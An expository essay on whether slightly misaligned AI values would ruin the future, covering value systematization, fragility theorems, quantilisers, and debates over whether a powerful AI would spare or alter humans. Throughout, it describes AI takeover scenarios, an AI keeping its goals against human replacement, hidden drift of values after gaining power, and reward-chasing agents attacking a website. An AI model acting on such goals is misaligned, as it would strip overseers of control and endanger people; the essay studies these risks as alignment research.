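Yudkowsky thinks nothing outside the agent would correct this. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he observes that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief through failed predictions, but not at goals that worked well in training and lead to terrible outcomes in new situations. There are many different sets of goals that an agent could hold consistently and endorse on reflection. Carlsmith is also sceptical of moral realism, and he thinks that without moral truths to guide it, little constrains reflection except consistency and where the agent started.

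This could be hard to detect because an AI might systematize its values only once it met new situations, so its good behaviour in earlier tests would have been sincere. Ngo compares such an AI to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

A commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent that cares about three things would let a simple principle covering all three replace them. The commenter argued that the agent would still care about the three things, though it might use the principle as a shortcut. Ngo replied that the old values often don't give a clear answer. An agent that values both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide between them when they conflict, or to say what counts as a lie. He compared this to what happened after Darwin, when people realised that their old idea that animals are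 "well fitted" to their surroundings had been too vague, rather than simply adding a theory to it.

His reply explains why an agent might want to clarify its values, but not why it would have to simplify them. Another commenter suggested that a mind could handle a conflict by adding an exception, much as chess experts' rules of thumb become more detailed with experience. Ngo himself calls the theory very speculative. He notes that people systematize their morals much more than their taste in food. He also expects AIs to be under less pressure to simplify than humans are, because artificial networks have more capacity, so he somewhat doubts that an AI would ever simplify its goals to something as absurd as paperclips.

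Häggström's paperclip AI has a clear goal and almost no reason to change it, whereas Ngo's AI has a mixture of vague, conflicting values that it must somehow resolve. Petersen and Ngo disagree about where that would lead. Present models look much more like Ngo's AI, since their choices vary with context and a little extra training can change their behaviour. So it seems unsafe to assume either that a future AI would keep the values we can measure now or that it would improve on them.

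### Two ways to end up apart

Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. *Value fragility* is the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly different values would be worth little when judged by the original ones. *Non-convergent reflection* is the claim that agents who start with slightly different desires and moral views will still have at least somewhat different values after they reflect.

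Whether reflection would make people's values converge is a separate question from whether values are fragile, meaning that even a small difference between two people's values could ruin the future for one of them. Suppose two people disagree slightly about how much animals matter, but would reach exactly the same view after enough thought. Their values would converge, even if any remaining difference would have ruined the future for one of them. Now suppose they would never agree, but each would be content in a world arranged to suit the other. In that case their values aren't fragile, even though they don't converge.

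A rough model shows how the two combine. Let *d* be the distance between two agents' values at the start, *r* the factor by which reflection multiplies that distance, and *k* the share of value that one agent loses for each unit of distance left when the other gets its way. The loss is then

$$L = k\,r\,d,$$

up to a maximum of 100%. Take a starting distance of 0.05. If values are fragile (*k* = 20) but reflection almost removes the difference (*r* = 0.01), the loss is 1%. It is also 1% if reflection makes the difference four times as large (*r* = 4) but the agents can tolerate it well (*k* = 0.05). With *k* = 20 and *r* = 4, everything is lost. It would also be lost if reflection left the distance unchanged, so even an AI that never altered its values would need to start very close to ours if values are fragile. (Whether they are fragile is a large question of its own.)

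### Whether humans would pass the same test

Neither claim is specific to AI, and in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers what happens when we apply both to other people. Yudkowsky has argued that a future would lose all its value if its inhabitants no longer got bored and repeated one perfect experience forever, or if they lived in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such futures. If they still felt that way after reflection, their goals would be roughly as bad by Yudkowsky's standards as the paperclip AI's goals are by everyone else's.

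Similar backgrounds don't guarantee similar goals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs. But Carlsmith says that with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, religious people and utilitarians agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but they would disagree wildly about what to do with a galaxy.

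Many human desires also favor particular people. Bob wants good things for himself and his family, and Sally wants them for herself and hers, so they could agree on what makes a good life and still not want each other to have all the resources. Carlsmith takes the reasoning to an absurd conclusion, where people can't trust their own future selves because reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, but uses it to show how much we would have to condemn if we applied the usual argument about AI without limits.

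One possible limit is that humans share far more than they notice. Their similar bodies, genes and brains might lead most of them to similar values after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". It may be true, but the two kinds of utilitarian have similar brains and still disagree. It is also hard to test, because there may be no single answer to what a person would value on reflection. The LessWrong comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, written in response to the essay, argues that people don't have one true set of values. What we conclude about someone's values depends on choices such as what to do when they say different things at different times.

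Another commenter in the same discussion objected that the argument would also count against ordinary population growth. If other people's values were so dangerous to us, each new person would make everyone already alive worse off by reducing their share of power. But the commenter doubted that any of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. Adding AIs might not make us worse off either, the commenter thought, provided that they were part of our culture and not especially warlike.

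One person in the discussion replied that ordinary life is the wrong place to look for evidence, because hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere and most people care about others at least a little for their own sake. They thought that perhaps 1% of people don't, that these people already do a lot of damage, and that a world where 90% were like that would be frightening. The first commenter answered that society runs mostly on self-interest, and that even a completely selfish baker has good reasons to obey the law and sell bread.

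Population growth shows that a newcomer with different values need not make us worse off, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could control everything, because no newborn gets that kind of power. Carlsmith notes that people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do as all-powerful dictators, and that checks and balances exist partly to prevent this. He still expects that a great many humans would do much better with such power than a paperclip AI would. If he is right, a future can be good even if the values of whoever controls it don't match ours exactly, and the argument for fearing small differences must be flawed, at least for differences between humans.

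## Why sharing most values may not mean sharing the best outcome

Suppose training goes well, an AI ends up with most human desires among its final goals, and reflection leaves them in place. The outcome would still depend on what the AI did with those desires once it had a great deal of power. The AI on the island of forest and fields shared one human desire, and it covered everything in trees. If values are fragile, an AI that shared 999 out of 1,000 human desires might not be much safer.

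### One missing value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind that has almost every human value but never gets bored. Such a mind could work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. The experience might include friendship, music and the satisfaction of solving a hard problem, but the friend, the tune and the problem would be the same each time.

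Removing other single values has a similar effect. A mind might know which feelings people most enjoy, but not that people want those feelings to be about something real. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Another mind might have every human value except the value of conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but no one would consciously enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last kind of mind is possible.

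He doesn't think every omission would be this bad. An AI that lacked only the human liking for cinnamon would presumably leave us a good future without cinnamon. He also doesn't want the future to resemble the present, and would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would exist only if something that wanted variety and enjoyment had worked to create it.

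### Whether any intelligent agent would get bored

One objection is that boredom is too useful for a superintelligence to lack. An animal that always feeds at the same bush never finds a better one. Every agent has to divide its time between exploring new options and using the best one it has found, and boredom may be evolution's rough solution to that problem. If so, a more intelligent agent would have a better kind of boredom, and its future would contain plenty of novelty.

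Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration and human boredom are different. An agent that explores only to find something better will stop when further searching isn't worth the effort, and then repeat its best discovery. People want some novelty for its own sake, even when they expect the new thing to be slightly worse.

A simple model shows how far apart the two can get. An agent will eat out on *T* evenings in a city with an unlimited supply of restaurants, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It tries *k* restaurants once each, then goes back to the best of them every evening. The best of *k* restaurants has an average quality of *k*/(*k* + 1), and the agent's total enjoyment is highest when

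$$k \approx \sqrt{2T}.$$

With 1,000 evenings, it should try about 44 restaurants, or about 4% of its evenings. With a million evenings, it should try about 1,400, or 0.14%. The longer its future, the smaller the share it should spend on anything new.

Real problems may be harder to exhaust than a list of restaurants. One reader of the essay suggested that a paperclip AI might never run out of hard mathematical problems that might each help it make more paperclips. Another replied that perfect play is often dull. The fastest known way to finish some video games is to stand still and twitch until the game breaks, and once someone has found that trick, there is nothing left to do but repeat it.

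Yudkowsky seems right that exploring as a means doesn't amount to valuing novelty as an end. But this doesn't establish how likely an AI is to lack the human kind of boredom. In the comments on his essay, he rated the chance of such boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip AI. Language models fit neither description, since they learn from text by people, who often complain about being bored.

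### Why the missing value gets nothing

An AI that doesn't care about novelty has nothing against it either, so one might expect some to survive by accident. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain why it might not. They describe the world by *L* attributes, each of which people want more of. The AI's goal depends on only *J* of these, where *J* is smaller than *L*. It solves the problem

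$$\max_s\ \tilde U(s_1,\dots,s_J)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(s_1,\dots,s_L)\le 0,$$

where *s*ᵢ is the amount of attribute *i*, *Ũ* is the AI's utility function, and *C* is a limit on resources. Raising any attribute uses up some of what is available. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem is that if the AI's changes to the world settle at a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were above that level, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final. An AI whose goal omits novelty could therefore remove all of it without disliking it, because the resources that support novelty have other uses.

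Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the wellbeing of the community. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. The total of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly as the system keeps reducing diversity and wellbeing. The same happens if they choose any other pair.

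The first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, since people might not miss the omitted attributes much. A second theorem gives conditions under which human utility ends up below any level one cares to name. It assumes the following:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and their utility has no sudden jumps. The AI's utility is similar, but it depends only on the attributes in its goal.
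- Resources are limited, and each increase in an attribute uses some of them.
- The AI pushes its own utility as high as it can go.
- For any level of human utility, the affordable outcomes that reach it form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the level of utility in question.

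Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the compactness condition to hold. If each extra unit of revenue helps people less than the last and requires them to give up at least as much, a trade that was worthwhile at the start will eventually become a bad one. The AI keeps making the trade because its utility function doesn't include what people lose.

### Dividing 100 units among four goods

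Much could depend on the form of human values. Suppose people care about health, friendship, freedom and novelty, and there are 100 units of resources to divide among them. An AI cares about the first three in the same way people do, and about nothing else.

People would put 25 units into each good. The AI would put 33.3 units into each of its three and none into novelty. If the value of an outcome to people is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, their own division is worth

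$$4\sqrt{25}=20,$$

and the AI's is worth

$$3\sqrt{33.3}\approx 17.3.$$

Suppose people value four goods equally and would divide 100 units of resources evenly among them, while an AI values only three of the goods and divides the units evenly among those. If the value to people is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, the AI's division is worth about 13% less than their own. If the value is the product of the four amounts, people's division is worth 25⁴, or 390,625, while the AI's is worth zero because one of the amounts is zero.

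The contrast becomes extreme with longer lists. If an AI shared 999 of 1,000 desires, people would lose about 0.05% of the value under the first rule and all of it under the second. So we can't determine whether an AI shares our best outcome just by counting shared desires. We also need to know whether human values add up independently or depend on one another.

A sum can also be fragile, because multiplying the four amounts ranks outcomes in the same order as adding their logarithms, and the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. Whether value is fragile depends on how bad it is to have none of one good when there is plenty of everything else.

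Human values probably include some that the others depend on and some that can be lost while the rest keep their worth. Music is of the second kind, since people can live well without it, though most would be sorry to lose it. Oxygen is of the first kind, because friendship is no use to someone who can't breathe. Yudkowsky's examples are most convincing when the other values seem to depend on the missing one, as enjoyment may depend on conscious experience. It is less clear that other values depend on novelty. Someone living through the best day for the ten-thousandth time, with no memory of the others, might enjoy it as much as the first. A reader who thinks those days are still worth something is treating novelty as one good among several.

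The AI in this example is also unusually harmless because it has no desires of its own. If it had seven, in addition to the three it shares with humans, and divided the resources equally among all ten, each would get 10 units. Human value would then fall to about 9.5 under the square-root rule. Partial overlap is worth less to humans when the AI has many other uses for the same resources.

Even a slight extra desire can lead to a bad outcome if it is for a means instead of an end. The main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) is an agent that passes through an instrumental goal on the way to a final goal with a large reward. After reaching the final goal, it must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, a number invented for illustration. An agent that keeps pursuing the final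 goal averages about 0.1 per step. If it also gets 5 for each step it spends at the instrumental goal, it does better by staying there permanently. It then never reaches the final goal again, even though it values that goal exactly as much as its designers do. Similarly, a man saving for a house may never buy one if he comes to enjoy the size of his bank balance.

### How low a missing value can fall

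In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth finds two weaknesses in the second theorem. He points out that optimising an incomplete goal makes people worse off than before only if the attributes it omits can fall far enough, and they may already be near their minimum.

In Neth's example, people care about the total of two goods, happiness and beauty. An AI that maximises only happiness ends with a total of about 4.25 and no beauty. This is a loss if people started with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but a slight gain if they started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Beauty can't fall below zero, which limits how much the AI can take away.

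The same is true of the four goods. Suppose the AI raises the total from 100 units to 1,000. Under the square-root rule, its three-way division is now worth about 55 to people, nearly triple the 20 they had when they ran things themselves, though they would still prefer a better AI. Under the product rule, the division is worth zero however much the AI produces.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible score. Most people would think there is some limit to how bad things can get, and an AI could still make things much worse than they need to be. He therefore prefers a simpler condition, that the best outcomes for people don't have every omitted attribute at its minimum. If that holds, the AI's best outcome can't be one of the best for people. This result is more plausible and less frightening, since it leaves open how large the loss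 would be.

### Leaving out a value or getting it slightly wrong

Grace accepts that removing a whole value can ruin the result, but doubts that an AI would make that sort of mistake. She compares values to human faces, which are "fragile" in the same sense because a face without a nose doesn't look human. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program that learns from thousands of photographs hardly ever does. She suggests that Yudkowsky's examples are like the child's drawing because in 2009 people expected that they would have to write human values down. An AI that learned them from examples would make smaller errors, spread over many values, and she says she can't describe a slight error of that kind that would be a disaster.

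The example of the four goods partly supports her claim. Suppose the AI gives novelty a weight of *w*, where the human weight is 1. Under the square-root rule, the AI multiplies the square root of the amount of novelty by *w*, while under the product rule, it raises the amount of novelty to the power *w*. The table shows how much of the possible value people get.

| AI's weight on novelty | Square-root rule | Product rule |
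|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.1 | 89.3% | 27.7% |
| 0 | 86.6% | 0% |

If an AI undervalues novelty by a tenth, people lose almost nothing, even under the rule where they would lose everything if it ignored novelty entirely. Near the best division of resources, a small shift from one good to another makes very little difference because the gain from one nearly offsets the loss from the other. So the missing-value examples don't show that small errors are dangerous.

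*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an AI could care about every human value and still produce an outcome that is bad for people. In its example, a restaurant AI cares about the number of meals it serves and about customer satisfaction, as its owners do. If it weighs them very differently than the owners do, it could serve a vast number of meals that nobody likes. More generally, if an outcome is bad for people but no attribute can be improved without reducing another, some AI goal that includes every attribute leads to that outcome. This doesn't answer Grace, though, because the weights may have to be badly wrong, as in the lower rows of the table.

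Another of their results comes closer to what Grace asked for. An AI controls two switches on a railway, which gives four possible outcomes. People rate these outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. The AI gives the first three the same scores but rates the crash 1, so it will choose the crash even though it agrees with people on three of the four outcomes.

With more outcomes, the AI could agree with people about a larger share of them and still do this. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, any test of how *often* an AI disagrees with people, however strict, will pass some goal that is highest exactly where people would be worst off. They also find that value is less fragile when people would be perfectly happy with many outcomes. In a world of 1,000 outcomes, 200 of which people consider perfect, an AI would have to be wrong about at least 201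 for its goal to guarantee the worst one.

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that these goals exist. They describe the one in their proof as "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural of the goals that pass a strict test to suit people well. To estimate how likely a bad one is, they would need to know which goals training tends to produce. The lack of that information also undermined the counting arguments.

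### What counts as a small difference

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, has argued that people can't say whether slight differences between goals are dangerous without first defining "slight". Two goals that seem similar to a person may be very different in the terms an AI uses, and nobody knows how to express the human sense of similarity as a formula.

The railway example shows why it matters how we measure the distance between the AI's values and people's. If distance means the share of outcomes on which they disagree, value is fragile, as Cross and colleagues proved. If distance instead means the largest disagreement about any single outcome, *ε*, the AI can overrate its own favourite outcome by at most *ε* and underrate people's favourite by at most *ε*. Its favourite can then be worse for people than their own by at most 2*ε*. For example, if scores run from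 0 to 1 and the AI's scores never differ from people's by more than 0.05, people lose no more than 0.1.

So there is a sense of "slightly different" in which value isn't fragile, however capable the AI is. Unfortunately, it is hard to check whether an AI's values are only slightly different in that sense. Developers can only sample its judgements, which tells them roughly how often it is wrong, and by how much, in the cases they try. They can't find its largest error among outcomes that nobody has thought of. Grace's evidence about faces has the same limit, since it comes from a sample of the faces that a program generates.

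Soares made much the same reply to her, saying he would be impressed when the image that a program scores as most facelike still looks human. Critics pointed out that the result depends on how one uses the program. A face generator produces an ordinary face when asked for its most typical one. To get something monstrous, one would have to take the part that scores how facelike an image is and search for the image with the highest score, which nobody does when they just want a picture of a face.

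The disagreement is about which of these an advanced AI would resemble. An AI that produced plans by imitating good human plans would be like the face generator, and Grace's comparison would be strong. But developers want plans that are better than any human's, and one participant argued that imitation can't provide them. To get better plans, developers reward results, and the AI searches for whatever scores well. As training relies more on reward and less on imitation, the comparison with faces gets weaker.

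### Fragile under what conditions

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks that people who ask whether value is fragile often leave the question incomplete. He defines fragility as how sensitive the quality of the future is to the motives of whoever shapes it, given a starting point and a way for those motives to have effects. Two people who agree about human values can therefore give opposite answers if one pictures a single AI taking over in a week and the other pictures thousands of AIs working under human supervision.

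A flawed goal that would be disastrous in an AI that searches for the highest possible score could do little harm in one that searches less hard. The harm also depends on how prepared society is. If people had learned to manage the effects of recommendation systems before companies released them, an error in such a system's goal would have mattered less.

Wentworth answered that the idea of fragility is useful only if people can study it without first agreeing on a story about the future. He would rather ask which changes to a utility function leave its highest-scoring outcome close to the best one by the original function, and treat the story only as a limit on which outcomes are reachable. Turner largely accepted this. Wentworth's approach also fits the earlier examples. The island AI's love of trees did no harm while the AI could reach only waste ground, and the 100 units and the floor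 at zero affected the result as much as the missing value did.

Turner's point still limits what Yudkowsky's conclusion proves. Even if human values are fragile when a single powerful AI acts on a fixed goal, it takes a separate argument to show that this will happen.

### How hard an AI optimises

Carlsmith thinks strong optimisation is an important part of the case for fragility, especially when values are close. An AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants to be happy will disagree almost at once about what to do with a factory. It is much less obvious when an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness would act differently from one that had the right idea. In ordinary situations, both would answer questions truthfully and refuse to help with a murder. They might differ only over strange outcomes that nobody would reach without searching very hard.

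Suppose an AI can choose from a million plans, whose value to people is spread evenly between 0 and 1. It ranks them as people would, except that it puts ten disasters, each worth 0, at the top. It then picks at random from some top portion of its ranking, rather than taking the top-ranked plan. Researchers call such an AI a *quantiliser*.

| AI picks at random from | Chance of disaster | Average value to people |
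|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0.001% | 0.500 |
| Top 10% | 0.01% | 0.950 |
| Top 1% | 0.1% | 0.994 |
| Top 0.1% | 1% | 0.990 |
| Top 0.01% | 10% | 0.900 |
| Top ten plans | 100% | 0 |

The AI's values are the same in every row, but choosing more selectively helps people a great deal at first and then ruins them. Early experience would be misleading, because each improvement in the AI would have made things better up to that point. The safest degree of selection also depends on how bad the disasters are. If each disaster counted as −1,000 instead of 0, picking from the top 1% would be slightly worse than nothing, while picking from the top 10% would still be worth about 0.85.

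*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. Unless people can convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable AI that maximises what they did convey will cause a catastrophe. But however little information they convey, there is some goal and some limit on the AI's capabilities that would leave people better off than they are now. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". The result is about a mathematical model, so it can't be used to find where the limit would lie for a real system.

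Many people who worry about AI would reply that a superintelligence won't stay in the safe rows of the table. They think an AI that can bring about either of two outcomes will choose the one it prefers, and that any desire in a very capable agent amounts to strong optimisation. Carlsmith considers this a substantial assumption, because it treats an AI as maximising a single utility function in everything it does, and he isn't convinced that all sophisticated agents would end up like that.

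Grace also doubts that a highly capable AI would relentlessly maximise a goal. Exact maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could have, so real agents only approximate it, some very loosely. She imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan, forecast and compare prices, but it wouldn't look for a technology to control shoppers' brains, since that isn't part of the pattern it learned. She thinks companies would also have commercial reasons to avoid relentless maximisers, because if strong optimisation of a slightly wrong goal is so harmful, weaker optimisation should already cause trouble for the system's buyers.

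That incentive is real, but it covers only harm that buyers notice and have to pay for. Developers also reward persistence, because a persistent agent finishes more tasks. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from perfect maximisers, but their persistence in chasing a score still led them to behave very differently from what anyone had wanted.

Developers could deliberately limit optimisation, and Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilisers and similar designs that might do this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other methods. The AI could leave every attribute outside its goal unchanged, which would prevent the draining that their theorems describe. This would be difficult in practice, because there are many such attributes and nobody has a complete list. Alternatively, people could give the AI a narrow goal, watch what happens and replace the goal before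 the losses outweigh the gains. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best outcome for people, even though none of the successive goals includes everything people value.

Replacing the goal works only if people can see the losses in time and the AI does not stop them. An AI usually has reason to keep its present goals, so it would have to want to leave people in control or lack the power to resist.

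## Whether a little care for humans would be enough

An AI that nobody could correct might still care about people a little. One of its many desires might be for humans to get what they want, with perhaps a billionth of the total weight. Some researchers think this *slight care* could save us, because a powerful AI might control so many resources that a billionth of them would keep everyone comfortable. Others think it would do nothing for us, or would lead to something we would hate.

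### What a billionth would buy

Earth receives 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024). An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and give up less than half a billionth of its energy.

Yudkowsky doesn't find this reassuring. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he says Arnault wouldn't give it to you if you asked. This is a good answer to the argument that a low price is itself a reason to pay. It is a weaker answer to the argument that an AI might care about humans slightly, because people do pay small sums for things they care about slightly. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would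 spend far more than that on the environment, on aliens, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

An AI that spared humans would probably give up more by slowing down or sheltering them than by leaving them sunlight. If it built factories as fast as it could, it would ruin the climate, so it would have to do one or the other to keep people alive. Any delay loses resources for good, since the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth.

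Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The way to preserve people that uses the fewest resources might be to scan their brains and run them as software, which would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving the Earth around them even more, though probably less than a billionth. An AI that cared very slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters.

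### How the AI would divide its resources

Whether an AI would pay even these prices depends on how much it values having more of what it already has. Suppose it controls *R* units of resources and gives *h* of them to humans. It puts a weight of *w* on humans and 1 − *w* on everything else. If the value of each part rises in direct proportion to its resources, the AI maximises

$$(1-w)(R-h)+wh.$$

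Suppose an AI gives weight *w* to human welfare and 1 − *w* to its other goals. Each unit of resources it gives to humans then gains it *w* and loses it 1 − *w*. If *w* is a billionth, the loss is always greater than the gain, so the AI gives humans nothing.

The result changes if returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. With logarithmic returns on both sides, the AI maximises

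$$(1-w)\ln(R-h)+w\ln h,$$

and its best choice is *h* = *wR*. Humans then get a billionth of everything, however much there is.

An AI's returns could also be logarithmic for one part and linear for the other. The last column of the table shows what humans get when *w* is a billionth and the AI controls a trillion units.

| Returns on its other desires | Returns on its care for humans | Humans get | Units, out of a trillion |
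|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | Nothing | 0 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | *wR* | 1,000 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | About *w* | 0.000000001 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | All but about 1/*w* | 999 billion |

In the third row, humans get a fixed amount regardless of *R*. That amount depends on the size of a unit, which is the quantity of resources that adds one point to the AI's other desires. If a unit is the output of one Sun, humans get twice the sunlight Earth receives now, whether the AI owns a single star or a billion galaxies. If a unit is a galaxy of 100 billion stars, they get 100 stars.

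The last row describes an AI whose other desires are nearly satisfied once it has a billion units. It has little use for the rest and gives it to humans only because it cares about them somewhat. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs things they want that are easy to provide, but warns that such AIs would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than people.

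### Slight preferences and slight shares

An AI that gives humans a billionth of the weight in its goals can therefore leave them with nothing or nearly everything. In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objected that Greenblatt had treated "slight caring" as if it meant a slight share of resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, unless they also want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy, and an AI with linear desires would weigh leaving it to humans against a galaxy's worth of other things it could have.

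Another reader of the notes suggested numbers for an AI's desires. The AI loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to spare us, but that depends on how many stars it would lose by doing so. If it had to give up a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it would kill everyone. It would also never give people a star to use as they liked, because it would gain only 10 points from what they did with it.

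Greenblatt replied that he uses "slight care" to mean being willing to spend about a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how rich one is. He thinks this is a natural way to care about others, since even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A critic called this a human quirk that would be unlikely to survive in a superintelligence, because a mind that generally ignored how much was at stake would be worse at many tasks.

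The critic's conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because an agent can notice exactly how much it would gain by killing and still refuse. But Greenblatt's definition of care already includes a willingness to give something up for humans, so it doesn't show how likely an AI is to care in that sense. An AI might sincerely prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, and say so whenever asked, but never give up anything to keep humans alive.

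### The dispute between Christiano and Soares

Christiano and Soares argued on LessWrong in 2023 about the idea that an AI might care slightly about humans. In the essay that started the exchange, Soares wrote that concern for all kinds of minds is part of human values and that an AI wouldn't automatically share it. Christiano didn't dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

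He defined kindness, for this purpose, as how much of its resources an agent would spend on helping whatever weak agents exist to get what they want. People have some of it. They like the look of cows in a field, but they also care a little about what the cows want, and would avoid "helping" in a way the cows would find perverse if they understood it. Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on weak agents, though cows would get only a small part of that. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, and asked why it should be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know. (He also thought that training gives AIs several routes to kindness.)

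Soares doubted that people care about weak agents' preferences in quite this way. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. An agent can easily avoid spending even a millionth of its resources on something if it prefers a slightly different alternative.

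He also thought that "satisfying humans' preferences" could mean many things. An AI might set aside a trillionth of its resources to grant wishes, and perhaps only the most careful people would make wishes that left them alive and well. It is hard to say what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the baby would grow up.

Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes asking others what they want. If some creatures hate the help they are offered, a kind person tries something else. He imagined a weaker species that can talk, whose members wonder what the approaching humans will do. One says the humans may leave them in peace, because humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care a little. Another is certain that the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thinks some utilitarians might do that, but most people would consult the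 creatures first. A helper who respects others' independence can avoid murdering them without working out what they would want after endless reflection.

Soares was more worried about help that nobody refuses. People might agree to every step and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophy. Another participant asked why a helper who feared causing such a result wouldn't leave the aliens alone.

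That reply is a good one when leaving someone alone takes no effort, but an AI that was using up the Sun would have to act to keep us alive, and so would have to decide what to preserve. Still, consulting people is a fairly simple safeguard, and it would rule out many of the worst results. Soares wrote that the exchange with Christiano had made him somewhat more inclined to expect an AI with random goals to keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, but he wasn't sure what his final view would be. He remained much more sceptical that such an AI would do right by humans.

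Oliver Habryka, another participant, accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might care about weak agents, though he thought it unlikely. His main doubt was whether this care would last. He thought that after enough reflection, a mind might find "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to be confused ideas, much as modern people no longer make plans around the spirits that were supposed to make plants grow. Someone objected that an AI with any kindness wouldn't choose to reflect in a way that led to something horrifying. Habryka answered that the result could horrify us without horrifying the AI.

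In the later discussion of Greenblatt's notes, a commenter posed a difficult case for Christiano's view of humans. The commenter described a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality says that the best future is to build a machine that turns them all into paperclips, including their children. These beings would strongly object if anyone tried to stop them, but the commenter predicted that many humans would want to intervene by force. If so, human kindness has conditions that the weaker party might never accept. But those humans would be trying to save the children's lives, which is different from using them for their atoms.

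### Care that changes what it cares about

In the 2025 online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up a small desire for every idea it meets, but they suppose for the sake of argument that one of its millions of desires is for "free people getting what they want". They still don't expect people to get a millionth or a billionth of a good future, because desires affect one another.

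One analogy is the human desire to preserve nature. Many conservationists would happily remove mosquitoes that kill children, or stop larvae from eating their way through living animals. With unlimited technology, people would probably change nature as well as preserve it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might also want to change them.

An AI that cares only slightly about humans is more likely to alter them to suit its other desires. Suppose it puts a billionth of its weight on humans living as they wish, and would consider that desire nine-tenths satisfied if it first made them a little more obedient. Altering them would then lose the AI only a tenth of a billionth of its total satisfaction. Any other desire that gains more than this from obedient humans will outweigh the loss, even one far too small to notice. Slight care may therefore be enough for the AI to shelter humans,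 but not enough to keep it from altering them to serve its other slight desires.

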